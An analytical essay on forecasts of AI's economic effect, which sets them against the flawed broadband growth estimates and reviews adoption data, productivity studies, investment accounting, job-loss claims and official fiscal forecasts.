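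Karger and colleagues also found that views on how fast AI will improve explained less of the disagreement than views on what very capable AI would do to the economy. Respondents who gave low forecasts mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, limits on infrastructure, and the long delays before earlier general-purpose technologies produced economic gains.

These are opinions, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The answers are also going out of date quickly. By late 2026 AI models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the slow scenario for 2030 came about four years early. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance and might now give it less, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario suggest that this would not change their growth figures much.

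Earlier surveys are less informative about growth. In 2025 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked prominent economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Karger and colleagues report that most expected productivity to rise but were unsure by how much.

### Where the comparison with broadband fails

Broadband lines became faster, but a household needs only one. In Koutroumpis's 2018 model, the gains from adoption end when everyone who wants a line has one. AI use has no such limit, because a firm can run as many copies of a system as it can pay for, and the range of work these systems can do keeps growing.

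The price of AI is also falling unusually fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

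Jones compares AI with computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a computer on a desk now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, while American growth stayed near 2%. If the price of AI kept falling 13-fold a year, it would match that fall in cost in about seven years. But the law firm example shows why falling costs alone may not help much. At an elasticity of 0.3, ten times as much drafting brings almost the whole gain, and making drafting another thousand times cheaper adds only one case, so further gains depend on whether AI learns to appear in court.

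AI differs from broadband most in that it can do some of the work and produce some of the ideas itself. Broadband helped people do their work, and Czernich and colleagues assumed that it also spread ideas. It could send a lawyer's documents faster, for example, but it couldn't argue the case. AI could therefore remove bottlenecks that no earlier communications technology could affect.

Some forecasters think this will happen very soon. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, the forecaster with the earliest timeline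 gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

If they are right, many weak links could be automated within a few years. They could still be wrong about the economic effects, which depend on hospitals, factories and building sites using these systems. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, found a median date of 2047 for AI outperforming people at all tasks, so experts have disagreed by about twenty years.

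### What carries over from broadband

Models of automation, like the task-based forecasts, do not compare rich countries with poor ones, so reverse causality can't inflate their estimates. But no past data contain the event they are meant to predict, and the modellers have to choose the most important numbers themselves.

Epoch AI acknowledges that there is very little evidence for many of GATE's main settings. The model's figure for the computing power needed to automate every task comes from a 2020 estimate based partly on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Its plausible range for that figure runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million. The modellers started from early software for recognising characters in images to estimate the computing power needed to run the simplest automated task.

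Jones and Tonetti have more historical data, but it does not determine long-run growth. They ran their model with 3% of tasks that AI can never do, with a share of human tasks that shrinks forever without reaching zero, and with complete automation. All three versions fit the same data since 1950, and if machines keep their historical lead, the growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes in one version and falls towards 0.5% in another. To estimate the share of tasks machines had taken over in each period, they asked ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. ChatGPT put the share at 81% in 2023, while GATE starts with 10% in 2025. The two models define tasks differently, so both figures could be right.

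The World Bank estimated its broadband coefficient from data, even if the coefficient measured the wrong thing. A forecast from a model of automation mostly reflects the modeller's assumption about how easily AI's work can replace other people's. Such a model is useful for working out what that assumption implies.

### Whether the broadband record should make us sceptical

The sceptics' best argument is that large estimates have to hold up against what actually happened. The broadband coefficients looked reasonable until someone multiplied them by the amount of broadband countries had. GATE's investment figure for 2025 differs from actual investment by a factor of more than a hundred. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the real rate. Computers and the internet were also supposed to change everything, yet growth in the richest countries stayed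 close to 2%.

Optimists can answer that this history covers only technologies that left most tasks to people, so it is weak evidence about a technology that might do nearly all of them. If one did, growth would explode in Jones and Tonetti's model too. Low forecasts also depend on a number nobody has measured well. Potlogea and Ho included several of the sceptics' objections in their model and still got very fast growth, so they find it hard to see how anyone can confidently rule it out.

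The optimists are right that the comparison with broadband doesn't apply to complete automation, because broadband offers no evidence for or against it. The sceptics have the better case for the years before that, when people still do many essential tasks and AI is another powerful tool to which the rest of the economy has to adapt. The broadband record can't show how long this period will last. It could be short if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, but a forecast that depends on a short period should be judged on the evidence about automation, not on how fast AI is spreading.

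## First measurements of AI's effect on output and productivity

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so researchers now have about four years of data in which to look for AI's effect on the economy. Several have started as the broadband researchers did, by comparing countries.

### Richer countries use more AI

The most detailed figures on AI use come from companies that sell it. Anthropic (2026) studied a million conversations with its Claude models and found that 1% more GDP per head is associated with 0.7% more Claude use per head. By that estimate, a country with twice the GDP per head of another uses Claude about 1.6 times as much per head. Anthropic said it did not know whether income drives adoption or reflects some other factor that does.

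Microsoft, which also sells AI, finds the same pattern across many AI services. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in early 2026, with 27.5% in the richer "Global North" and 15.4% in the "Global South". Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), who designed the measure for Microsoft, report in *Measuring AI Diffusion* a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per head, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both.

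Economists could have drawn almost the same chart for broadband in 2005, with the same uncertainty about whether adoption raised income or income raised adoption. For AI, the first explanation is easy to dismiss so far, because Norway was far richer than Kenya long before people used chatbots. Income must lead to AI use, or something else must lead to both. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tested whether countries use more AI because more of their jobs involve tasks AI can help with. This exposure predicted adoption well on its own, but added almost nothing once the regression included income and the share of white-collar workers. Relating growth to AI adoption therefore largely means relating it to income and type of work.

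Part of Microsoft's correlation with income also comes from the way it calculates AI use:

AI users = share of Microsoft's users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The middle term runs from 0.1 in the countries with the fewest computers to 1 in those with the most. If 30% of computer users use AI in both kinds of country, the formula gives 3% in the first and 30% in the second before the adjustment for phones. People without a computer probably use less AI, but the size of the gap depends on assumptions. The phone adjustment, for example, assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use.

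Some countries' figures come partly or entirely from other countries' data. Where few people agree to share data, Misra and colleagues blend the national figure with the world average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that countries with too little data get their region's average, which is why several in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. A regression that treated these figures as independent observations would look more precise than it is.

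Microsoft also reports that adoption is growing "more than twice as fast" in the North. Between late 2025 and early 2026 it rose by 2.8 percentage points there and 1.3 in the South, which are relative increases of 11% and 9%. Since early 2025 the gap has widened from 9.8 points to 12.1, but the North's adoption rate has gone only from 1.75 to 1.79 times the South's. Anthropic, which measures use in relative terms, saw no sign between August and November 2025 that low-use countries were catching up or falling further behind. The two findings could easily seem contradictory, but they are compatible because Microsoft's claim is based on percentage points.

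*Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026), a reanalysis for the AI Disclosures Project, divided the countries in Anthropic's data into three income groups. An extra 1% of income went with 0.76% more Claude use in the poorest group, 0.44% in the middle group and 0.63% in the richest. Allowing the relationship to differ between groups widened the interval around the global estimate from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74. Strauss concluded that middle-income countries use more AI than their wealth predicts, but this doesn't follow from the middle group's smaller coefficient. A smaller coefficient means only that use rises less with income within the group, and the whole group could still lie above or below the global line.

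His better point is that the regression of AI use on income gives no evidence on whether productivity gains appear where people adopt AI early. Anthropic's head of economics had told the *Financial Times* that living standards could diverge if they do.

### Growth regressions with AI in place of broadband

A few researchers have tried to relate AI to growth. Raúl Katz, who co-wrote the broadband studies of German districts, Panama and the Philippines, published *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI* with Jung in May 2026. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* in 2025. *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) compares rich countries, and Kjosevski, Petkovski and Stojkov study the European Union.

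| Study | Countries | Outcome and years | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Jung | 67 | GDP and labour productivity, late 2022 to mid-2025 | Visits to six AI websites | GDP up 0.008%; productivity up 2.5–5.7% in a second test |
| *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* | 56 | Industries' output, 2022 to 2023 | Industries' exposure and countries' readiness | Larger gains in exposed industries and better-prepared countries |
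| *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* | 20 | TFP growth, 2018–2023 | Share adopting AI | From −0.006 to 0.055 points of growth per point of adoption |
| Kjosevski and colleagues | 27 | Labour productivity, 2019–2024 | Readiness for AI | Positive but modest |

*Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* has the same timing problem as the World Bank's broadband regression, because nearly five of the six years of growth it covers came before ChatGPT. Its estimate is also fragile. In one version, adoption that is ten percentage points higher is associated with TFP growth that is 0.55 percentage points higher per year, but in two others the relationship is slightly negative.

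The BIS study compares years on either side of ChatGPT's release, but doesn't measure how much AI anyone used. It combines American data on which industries rely most on knowledge work with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index of countries' digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Knowledge-based industries in well-prepared countries grew faster between 2022 and 2023. Good infrastructure and skilled workers help such industries with or without AI, so the finding would be much stronger evidence of AI's effect if the same pattern were absent in an earlier year, such as 2018. Kjosevski and colleagues also measure countries' readiness for AI instead of their use of it, and most of the years they study came before generative AI was widely available.

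Katz and Jung study the relevant period, late 2022 to mid-2025, and measure AI use directly by counting visits to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity. They model GDP as the product of capital and several kinds of workers, and let AI multiply each worker's productivity. They find that AI made nearly every group of workers more productive but raised the average country's GDP by only 0.008% over the period.

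The units in this model are hard to believe. In the published equation, AI multiplies a worker's output by e^(coefficient × visits in millions). The coefficient is 0.25 for workers with only primary education and 0.19 for the rest, and the data average 19 million visits. Taken literally, the equation implies that AI has made the first group about 127 times as productive and the second about 38 times. The regression may have used a different unit from the one listed; otherwise, the coefficients can't be estimates of productivity. The measure also counts total visits, not visits per person, so the same habits produce a much larger figure in India than in Luxembourg.

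The second test is a difference-in-differences. It counts a country as treated once its visits pass a threshold, and compares its labour productivity with that of countries still below the threshold.

| Threshold, visits per 100 people | Estimated gain in labour productivity | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0% | No |
| 75 | 5.7% | Yes |
| 100 | 4.9% | Yes |
| 125 | 2.5% | Only at the 10% level |

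Katz and Jung present this as support for the first result, but the gains are hundreds of times larger than in that one. Katz and Jung hold capital per worker constant, so the gains are close to TFP gains, and the significant ones are four to nine times what Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade. A critical mass of users would explain why AI has no effect below some threshold, but not why the effect shrinks as the threshold rises. The effect may shrink partly because a higher threshold puts more heavy users of AI in the comparison group.

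Katz and Jung checked whether early and late adopters had been on the same path beforehand, and found no significant difference. For the threshold with the largest significant gain, this check had a p-value of 0.12 and only 239 observations, so it could easily have missed a difference. The sample includes Russia and Ukraine, whose economies were changing because of the war, and leaves out Japan and Canada. The measure of AI use leaves out Chinese services other than DeepSeek and most of what firms do with AI through their own software.

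### What workers and firms report

Data on workers and firms allow closer comparisons, though one firm's gains may come at another's expense, as with broadband. People also use the word "adoption" loosely when describing these data. Microsoft counts 31.3% of working-age Americans as AI users, while only about 4% of American firms used AI in their core business in 2024. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that about 70% of firms use AI in some way. A rise of ten percentage points in adoption would therefore mean something different under each measure.

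Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, near the bottom of the OECD's range for the United States.

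Workers report larger savings. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in late 2024 for a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. People who used generative AI at work said it saved them 5.4% of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4% of hours. The researchers estimated that this could raise productivity by 1.1%, more than Acemoglu's ten-year total. But the estimate depends on workers' memory and on whether they use the saved time for more work.

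In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared similar workers whose employers did and did not encourage AI use, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or recorded hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time.

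This study has one of the better designs in the field, and its evidence on pay and hours in the first two years is convincing. But it doesn't measure output. A firm could produce more with the same staff on the same pay, with the benefit going to customers or owners.

Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), economists at the BIS and the European Investment Bank, studied more than 12,000 European firms and found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no loss of jobs. To deal with reverse causality, they used the adoption rate of similar American firms as an instrument for each European firm's adoption. A European firm's good year can't change how many American firms use AI, but a worldwide boom in an industry could raise both American adoption and European productivity. Briglauer and colleagues' instrument for broadband has the same weakness.

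The 4% is also hard to reconcile with the executives' answers. If 70 of every 100 firms use AI and at most 20 noticed any effect, those 20 would need an average gain of about 14% for the mean gain across all 70 to be 4%. The countries and definitions differ, and an executive might overlook a small gain, so both studies could be roughly right. The instrument may also overstate the gain.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the choice is related to how well they are doing. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, acknowledges that a positive link between AI and productivity could arise because banks that were already improving adopted AI, or because productivity gains paid for its adoption.

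*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) uses the number of AI policies in a Chinese firm's province as an instrument, drawing on 1,343 policies from 2016 to 2022. A province that promotes AI probably promotes other industries too, so the researchers test whether the policies predict productivity at firms that did not invest in AI. They should not if the instrument is valid. The test works well for detecting help that reaches every firm, but it would miss grants or tax breaks that go mainly to technology companies.

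*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) compares firms by how much of their payroll, before November 2022, went to occupations that generative AI can perform. Firms could not have chosen their staff in response to ChatGPT before it existed. To get the gain for each firm that adopts, the study uses:

gain per adopter = difference in productivity growth between two groups ÷ difference in their adoption rates

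If the more exposed group gained 0.5% more and its adoption rate was ten points higher, the gain per adopter would be 0.5% ÷ 0.10, or 5%. Dividing by a small difference in adoption magnifies errors, as it did in the broadband estimates based on old telephone networks. If exposed firms would have gained 0.2% more anyway, perhaps because demand for digital services rose after the pandemic, that would account for 2 of the 5 points. The study therefore reports the gain per adopter only where adoption clearly differs between the groups.

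*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use generative AI in all 35 European countries it covered, though the link was about nine times as strong in Norway as in Romania or Portugal. With the ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, which Acemoglu and the OECD also use, the estimated effect fell by more than half after the researchers controlled for education, computer use and workplace. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in tasks but also, to a large extent, who works with a computer.

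If AI were already raising productivity across the economy, the gains should appear first in the industries most exposed to it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by US Federal Reserve staff, compares American industries by exposure. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries, but this was also true before generative AI, and the trends have stayed about the same. The note's possible explanations for the lack of change include bottlenecks inside firms and shallow use of AI.

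### Spending on AI is not the same as productivity

AI has also affected American GDP through investment, as companies spend enormous sums on data centres. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025.

Much of that equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $20 million. Nvidia designs most of the chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, and firms in Mexico and elsewhere assemble many of the servers.

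Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, economists at the Bank of Italy, made this correction for 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). It lowered the contribution of technology investment to first-quarter growth from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The table gives growth at yearly rates and the contributions in percentage points.

| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth | Technology investment, minus imports | Consumer spending |
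|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3.8% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.3% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Carpinelli and colleagues put the contribution at around 20% of growth over the nine months, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15%. Either share is large for a category that makes up about 4% of GDP, but far below 92%. The category also includes ordinary office computers and software, so AI's own share is smaller. But companies may have imported some equipment early to avoid new tariffs and kept it in stock, in which case subtracting those imports from investment would understate the contribution.

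Soto and colleagues used a broader definition of AI-related spending that adds data-centre buildings and power facilities, and subtracted only part of the trade in computers because some imports go to consumers. They found that this spending added meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but the net effect varied a lot from quarter to quarter. Their power category includes grid work unrelated to AI. Headline spending by technology companies is an even rougher measure of AI investment, since only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear.

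Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on data centres rises from $300 billion to $400 billion, the increase adds to that year's growth, whether or not the data centres make anyone more productive. If spending then stays at $400 billion, it adds nothing to the next year's growth, even though companies are still building at a record pace.

Data centres may still add to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, against running costs of about $0.2 million. They conclude that yearly sales from new data centres could be as large as the investment in them. This assumes that the chips are fully used and rented at listed prices, but large customers negotiate discounts and the price of AI is falling fast. A household's chatbot subscription counts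 directly in GDP, but when an insurer buys the same service, GDP rises only if the insurer's output becomes more valuable or it needs less of something else.

In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article in the IMF's magazine, Estevao (2026) argues that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effect on productivity. Firms often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense instead of an investment, so the statistics leave out part of what the firms are building.

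### The missing white-collar jobs

Some researchers look for AI's effect in jobs instead of output. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. The study found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

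The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million is the difference between a count and an assumed trend line. A hypothetical economy shows how much the second figure depends on the choice of line. It had 40 million white-collar jobs at the end of 2019 and has 41.4 million seven years later.

| Assumed growth without AI, % a year | Jobs expected after seven years | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 million | None |
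| 1.0 | 42.9 million | 1.5 million |
| 1.5 | 44.4 million | 3.0 million |

Changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point is enough to create or remove the whole gap. In the United States, the decade before the pandemic was a long recovery from the 2008–09 recession, and a trend fitted to a recovery usually predicts too much growth. A trend that starts before the recession would be flatter.

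The starting month also affects the count. Firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply, so April 2023 is close to a high point. It also came only five months after ChatGPT's release, when very few firms had changed how they worked. AI is therefore unlikely to have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it. Slow hiring could result from AI or from the earlier heavy hiring and higher interest rates. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of younger workers more than it is causing layoffs.

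By contrast, employment of software developers, who use AI more than almost anyone, has risen. Microsoft, which sells coding tools, cites official figures showing that developer employment grew by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and was 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. Microsoft suggests that cheaper programming may have increased the demand for software. That is plausible, but these figures need to be compared with a trend too, since employment might have grown even faster without AI.

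## How much weight decision-makers should give these forecasts

Governments must set budgets before this evidence is settled, as they did with broadband. Around 2010, Australia planned a fibre network for 93% of its premises, New Zealand committed NZ$1.5 billion to bring fast broadband to 75% of its people, and the United States put $7.2 billion of stimulus money into broadband. All three justified the spending partly by its expected economic benefits.

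### What the subsidies bought

In *The Contribution of Broadband to Australia's Economic Growth*, a 2010 review, Endres found no study that had measured afterwards how broadband affected the country's output, jobs or wages. Researchers had mostly surveyed firms or used economy-wide models instead. In a survey for Cisco, which makes network equipment, firms reported saving 6.3% of their costs with broadband and 1.5% with dial-up. Endres thought such figures were upper limits at best, because firms probably counted all savings from online services, including those that did not need a faster connection.

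The models had a different weakness. They took a productivity gain as an input and calculated its effect on GDP, so their results could not show whether the gain would happen. One model estimated that connecting 98% of Australians would raise the level of GDP by 1.4% after five or six years, about as much as the better cross-country studies later found for ten more lines per 100 people. Australian ministers therefore had a modest estimate available when the Broadband Commission was promising 1.3 percentage points of extra growth.

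These studies can't measure the losses from relying on the larger figure, since governments and companies would have built some of the networks anyway. A cost-benefit study better shows where an inflated estimate does damage. In *Go for Gigabit?*, Briglauer and Gugler (2019) used data on 27 EU countries from 2003 to 2015 and found that 1% more adoption of full-fibre broadband adds 0.002% to 0.005% to GDP, on top of the effect of basic broadband. They compared these benefits with industry estimates of construction costs and found that subsidies were justified up to about 50% coverage, but expected net losses at 100%.

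The result occurs because costs rise with coverage, as the last homes are the most remote. Each row represents a quarter of the homes in this invented country, starting with the cheapest to connect.

| Quarter of homes | Cost | Net gain if the true benefit is 100 | Net gain if the estimated benefit is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 60 | 260 |
| Second | 60 | 40 | 240 |
| Third | 130 | −30 | 170 |
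| Fourth | 250 | −150 | 50 |

A government relying on the estimate would connect everybody and lose 80 overall, whereas with the true figure it would stop halfway and gain 100. The first two quarters of the programme were worth building under either figure, so the error only affected the decision to build the expensive half.

Ivan Kandilov and Mitch Renkow evaluated the US agriculture department's loans and grants for rural broadband. Their early work found no measurable effect from the main loan programme, and in 2020 they published another study to estimate a rate of return. A null result soon after a loan is weak evidence of failure, because the company still has to build the network and customers have to find uses for it. But it does show that a government can lend for years before anyone knows whether the loans raised local incomes.

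The Commission warned poor countries against relying on mobile broadband, which it thought would condemn them to a "low-speed path". They still have only 0.6 fixed lines per 100 people, so few can have followed the advice, and they probably lost less than following it would have cost. Kenny called the case for subsidising fixed networks very weak, partly because of what else the money could buy. He cites Kentaro Toyama's comparison of a $100 school computer with deworming pills, which cost 50 cents per child per year. The price of one computer would treat 200 children for a year.

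### Six tests

Anyone who asked the right questions at the time could have found most of the faults in the broadband estimates. The table lists six of these questions and what someone asking each would have found.

| Question about a forecast | What it reveals about the broadband figures |
|---|---|
| Is the gain a level effect or a growth effect? | People quoted a permanent rise in growth, but the better studies found a one-off gain of 1% to 2% for ten more lines |
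| Does the implied total fit history? | The broadband that rich countries had by 2014 should have added 3.4 points a year to their growth |
| Is the predicted change within the range of the data? | The step was ten more lines, for countries that had about three |
| Who paid for the forecast or promoted it? | Telecoms companies funded several studies, and the telecoms magnate Carlos Slim co-chaired the Commission |
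| Does it repeat another study? | Six of the nine studies in the Commission's table drew on about three pieces of evidence |
| What happens when one input changes? | In one dataset, the gain from ten more lines ran from 1.1% to 8.2%, depending on the years and method |

The tests don't deserve equal weight. An estimate that fails the history test, because it implies growth nobody has ever seen, is almost certainly wrong, whoever produced it. A sponsor with an interest in the result is only a reason to apply the other five tests more carefully. The history test, which Kenny applied to mobile phones, is also the easiest, since it needs one multiplication and a table of past growth rates.

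### Testing Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI, once widely used, would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for ten years. This forecast is a good one to test because it is still widely quoted. In 2026, AI Frontiers used it as its example of a forecast in which markets overcome the obstacles to adoption.

The gain is a level effect. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for ten years would leave output per worker 16% higher than without AI. Someone planning pensions over thirty years who sees only the yearly figure might apply it to the whole period and expect a gain of 56%.

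The forecast is only just plausible by historical standards. American labour productivity grew by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024, so adding 1.5 points gives 3.5%. That is faster than growth during the internet boom (2.2%) or in Europe when electricity spread (3.1%). A decade of such growth would be exceptional, but far less implausible than the broadband coefficients.

The ten years also have no clear start date, which makes the forecast difficult to prove wrong. They may have already begun if any use of AI by firms counts, but they have hardly started if only use in their core business counts.

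The forecast extrapolates far beyond the range of its data. Its figure of 2.6% a year faster growth comes from firms that adopted AI early, and because the forecast was published within months of ChatGPT's release, it must have relied mostly on studies of older kinds of AI. It applies those results to a whole economy and a new technology.

Goldman Sachs earns fees when companies raise money, so it gains if investors are enthusiastic about AI. But it also has clients who would lose money on a bad forecast. Its evidence on growth at firms is different from the customer service and writing experiments that Acemoglu and the OECD team use. Agreement between the two kinds of evidence would give the forecasts some support, but Acemoglu's forecast is about a fifteenth of Goldman Sachs's.

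Changing one input at a time shows where the forecast is fragile. Treated as a simple product, the 1.5-point forecast is 2.6 points multiplied by 58% of the economy. If AI reached 40% instead, as in the OECD's central scenario for the leading countries, the forecast would be about 1.0 point. If half of the 2.6 points came from firms that were growing faster anyway, it would be 0.75. Spreading the original gain over twenty years instead of ten would also give about 0.75, and halving the gain as well would give less than 0.4.

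### Discounting a noisy estimate

A forecast with these weaknesses deserves some weight. A standard statistical way to decide how much is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate closer to a prior expectation the noisier the estimate is. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a finance ministry has an estimate of 1.5 points a year with a standard error of 0.75. Before seeing it, the ministry expected a new technology to add about 0.5 points, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.4. That prior treats a gain like the internet boom's 0.8 points as quite ordinary and one like electricity's 1.3 points as rare. The weight on the new estimate is:

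weight = prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + standard error²) = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.5625) = 0.22

The ministry should therefore move 22% of the way from 0.5 to 1.5, which gives about 0.72 points a year.

The answer depends on the prior, so a ministry with a prior of 1.0 would end at 1.1. It also depends on the standard error, and published standard errors usually account only for chance. Doubling the error to 1.5, to allow for doubts about the method, lowers the answer to 0.57.

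Shrinking a biased estimate towards a sceptical prior doesn't remove the bias. The World Bank's broadband coefficient for rich countries is 1.21 percentage points of annual growth for every ten lines per 100 people, with a standard error of 0.42. Combining it with a prior centred on 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, reduces it to 0.39, about a third of the original. But rich countries now have 39 lines per 100 people, so even the smaller coefficient implies 1.5 points of extra growth every year. A ministry that made this adjustment would have corrected for noise, but the main problem was reverse causality, in which growth leads to more broadband.

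Discounting also provides very little information about extreme outcomes. In the first example, the calculation puts the chance of a gain above 3 points at less than one in a billion. That estimate is so low because of the bell curves the ministry assumed and a prior based on past technologies, whose record can't rule out the fast growth in the models of automation.

If the ministry gives a 10% chance to a scenario in which AI adds 5 points a year and keeps the 0.72 estimate for the other 90%, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 5, or about 1.15 points a year.

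| Chance of the 5-point regime | Average forecast, points a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 1.15 |
| 20% | 1.58 |

A small change in the probability of the extreme regime moves the average more than most disagreements about the ordinary regime do. The ministry expects an outcome near 0.7, with a small chance of a completely different one, and doesn't expect the average of 1.15 itself to occur, so it needs to keep both numbers.

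### What official forecasters assume about AI

Official forecasters have chosen low figures. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026), which prepares projections for the US Congress, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and calls its projections "highly uncertain". It forecasts that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports the same assumption as a total, with output 1% higher by 2036 than without AI. This is close to Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest of the well-known ones.

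The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, assumes more. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, projects that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, and calls the scale and timing "highly uncertain". The OECD team's range for Britain was higher, at 0.4 to 1.3 over ten years, but the two estimates are closer if the gains come late. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. Jonathan Haskel, one of the three members responsible for the October forecast, also co-wrote the study by Bontadini and colleagues, which put the European gain at about 0.3.

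| Forecaster | Baseline | Contribution of AI | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | US growth of 1.8% a year, 2027–2036 | 0.1 points a year | Two-thirds chance that growth before inflation averages 2.7% to 5.1% a year to 2036 |
| OBR, October 2026 | UK productivity growth rising to 1.1% in 2031 | 0.2 points a year by the medium term | Productivity growth 0.5 points higher or lower: borrowing £50 billion lower or £40 billion higher by 2030–31 |
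| IMF, April 2026 | World growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027 | A risk in both directions | Disappointment over AI could cut investment |

The American range, from CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), is 2.4 percentage points wide, 24 times the 0.1 points that the CBO assumes AI will contribute. The White House expects growth of 3.0% a year, 1.2 points above the CBO's figure, so the gap between the two official forecasts is 12 times AI's assumed contribution.

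A small change in a forecast can still determine whether a government meets its own fiscal rules. The British government must run a current budget surplus in 2029–30, and the OBR expects one of £15 billion. If 0.5 percentage points less productivity growth raises borrowing by £40 billion, losing the 0.2 points expected from AI would proportionally raise it by about £16 billion. That is a rough upper estimate, because AI's contribution builds up gradually and the surplus and borrowing figures are for neighbouring years. Even so, a good part of the expected surplus depends on a productivity gain that hasn't appeared yet.

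The OBR has also tended to be too optimistic about productivity. Its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* says it cut its medium-term growth assumption from around 2.2% to 1¼% over ten years because growth kept falling short of its forecasts. Estimates of past growth are uncertain too. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office changed how it measures working hours, which raised its estimate of growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 from 0.4% a year to 1.0%. That revision is three times as large as the expected effect of AI. Growth in output per worker, which matters more for tax revenue, hardly changed.

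The ranges in these forecasts probably understate the chance of a break with the past. The OBR bases its probability bands on its past forecast errors and assumes that future errors will be similar. Those errors cover a financial crisis and a pandemic, but no period in which machines took over most work. Rapid AI-driven growth could therefore fall outside every band on the chart even if the forecasters don't consider it impossible.

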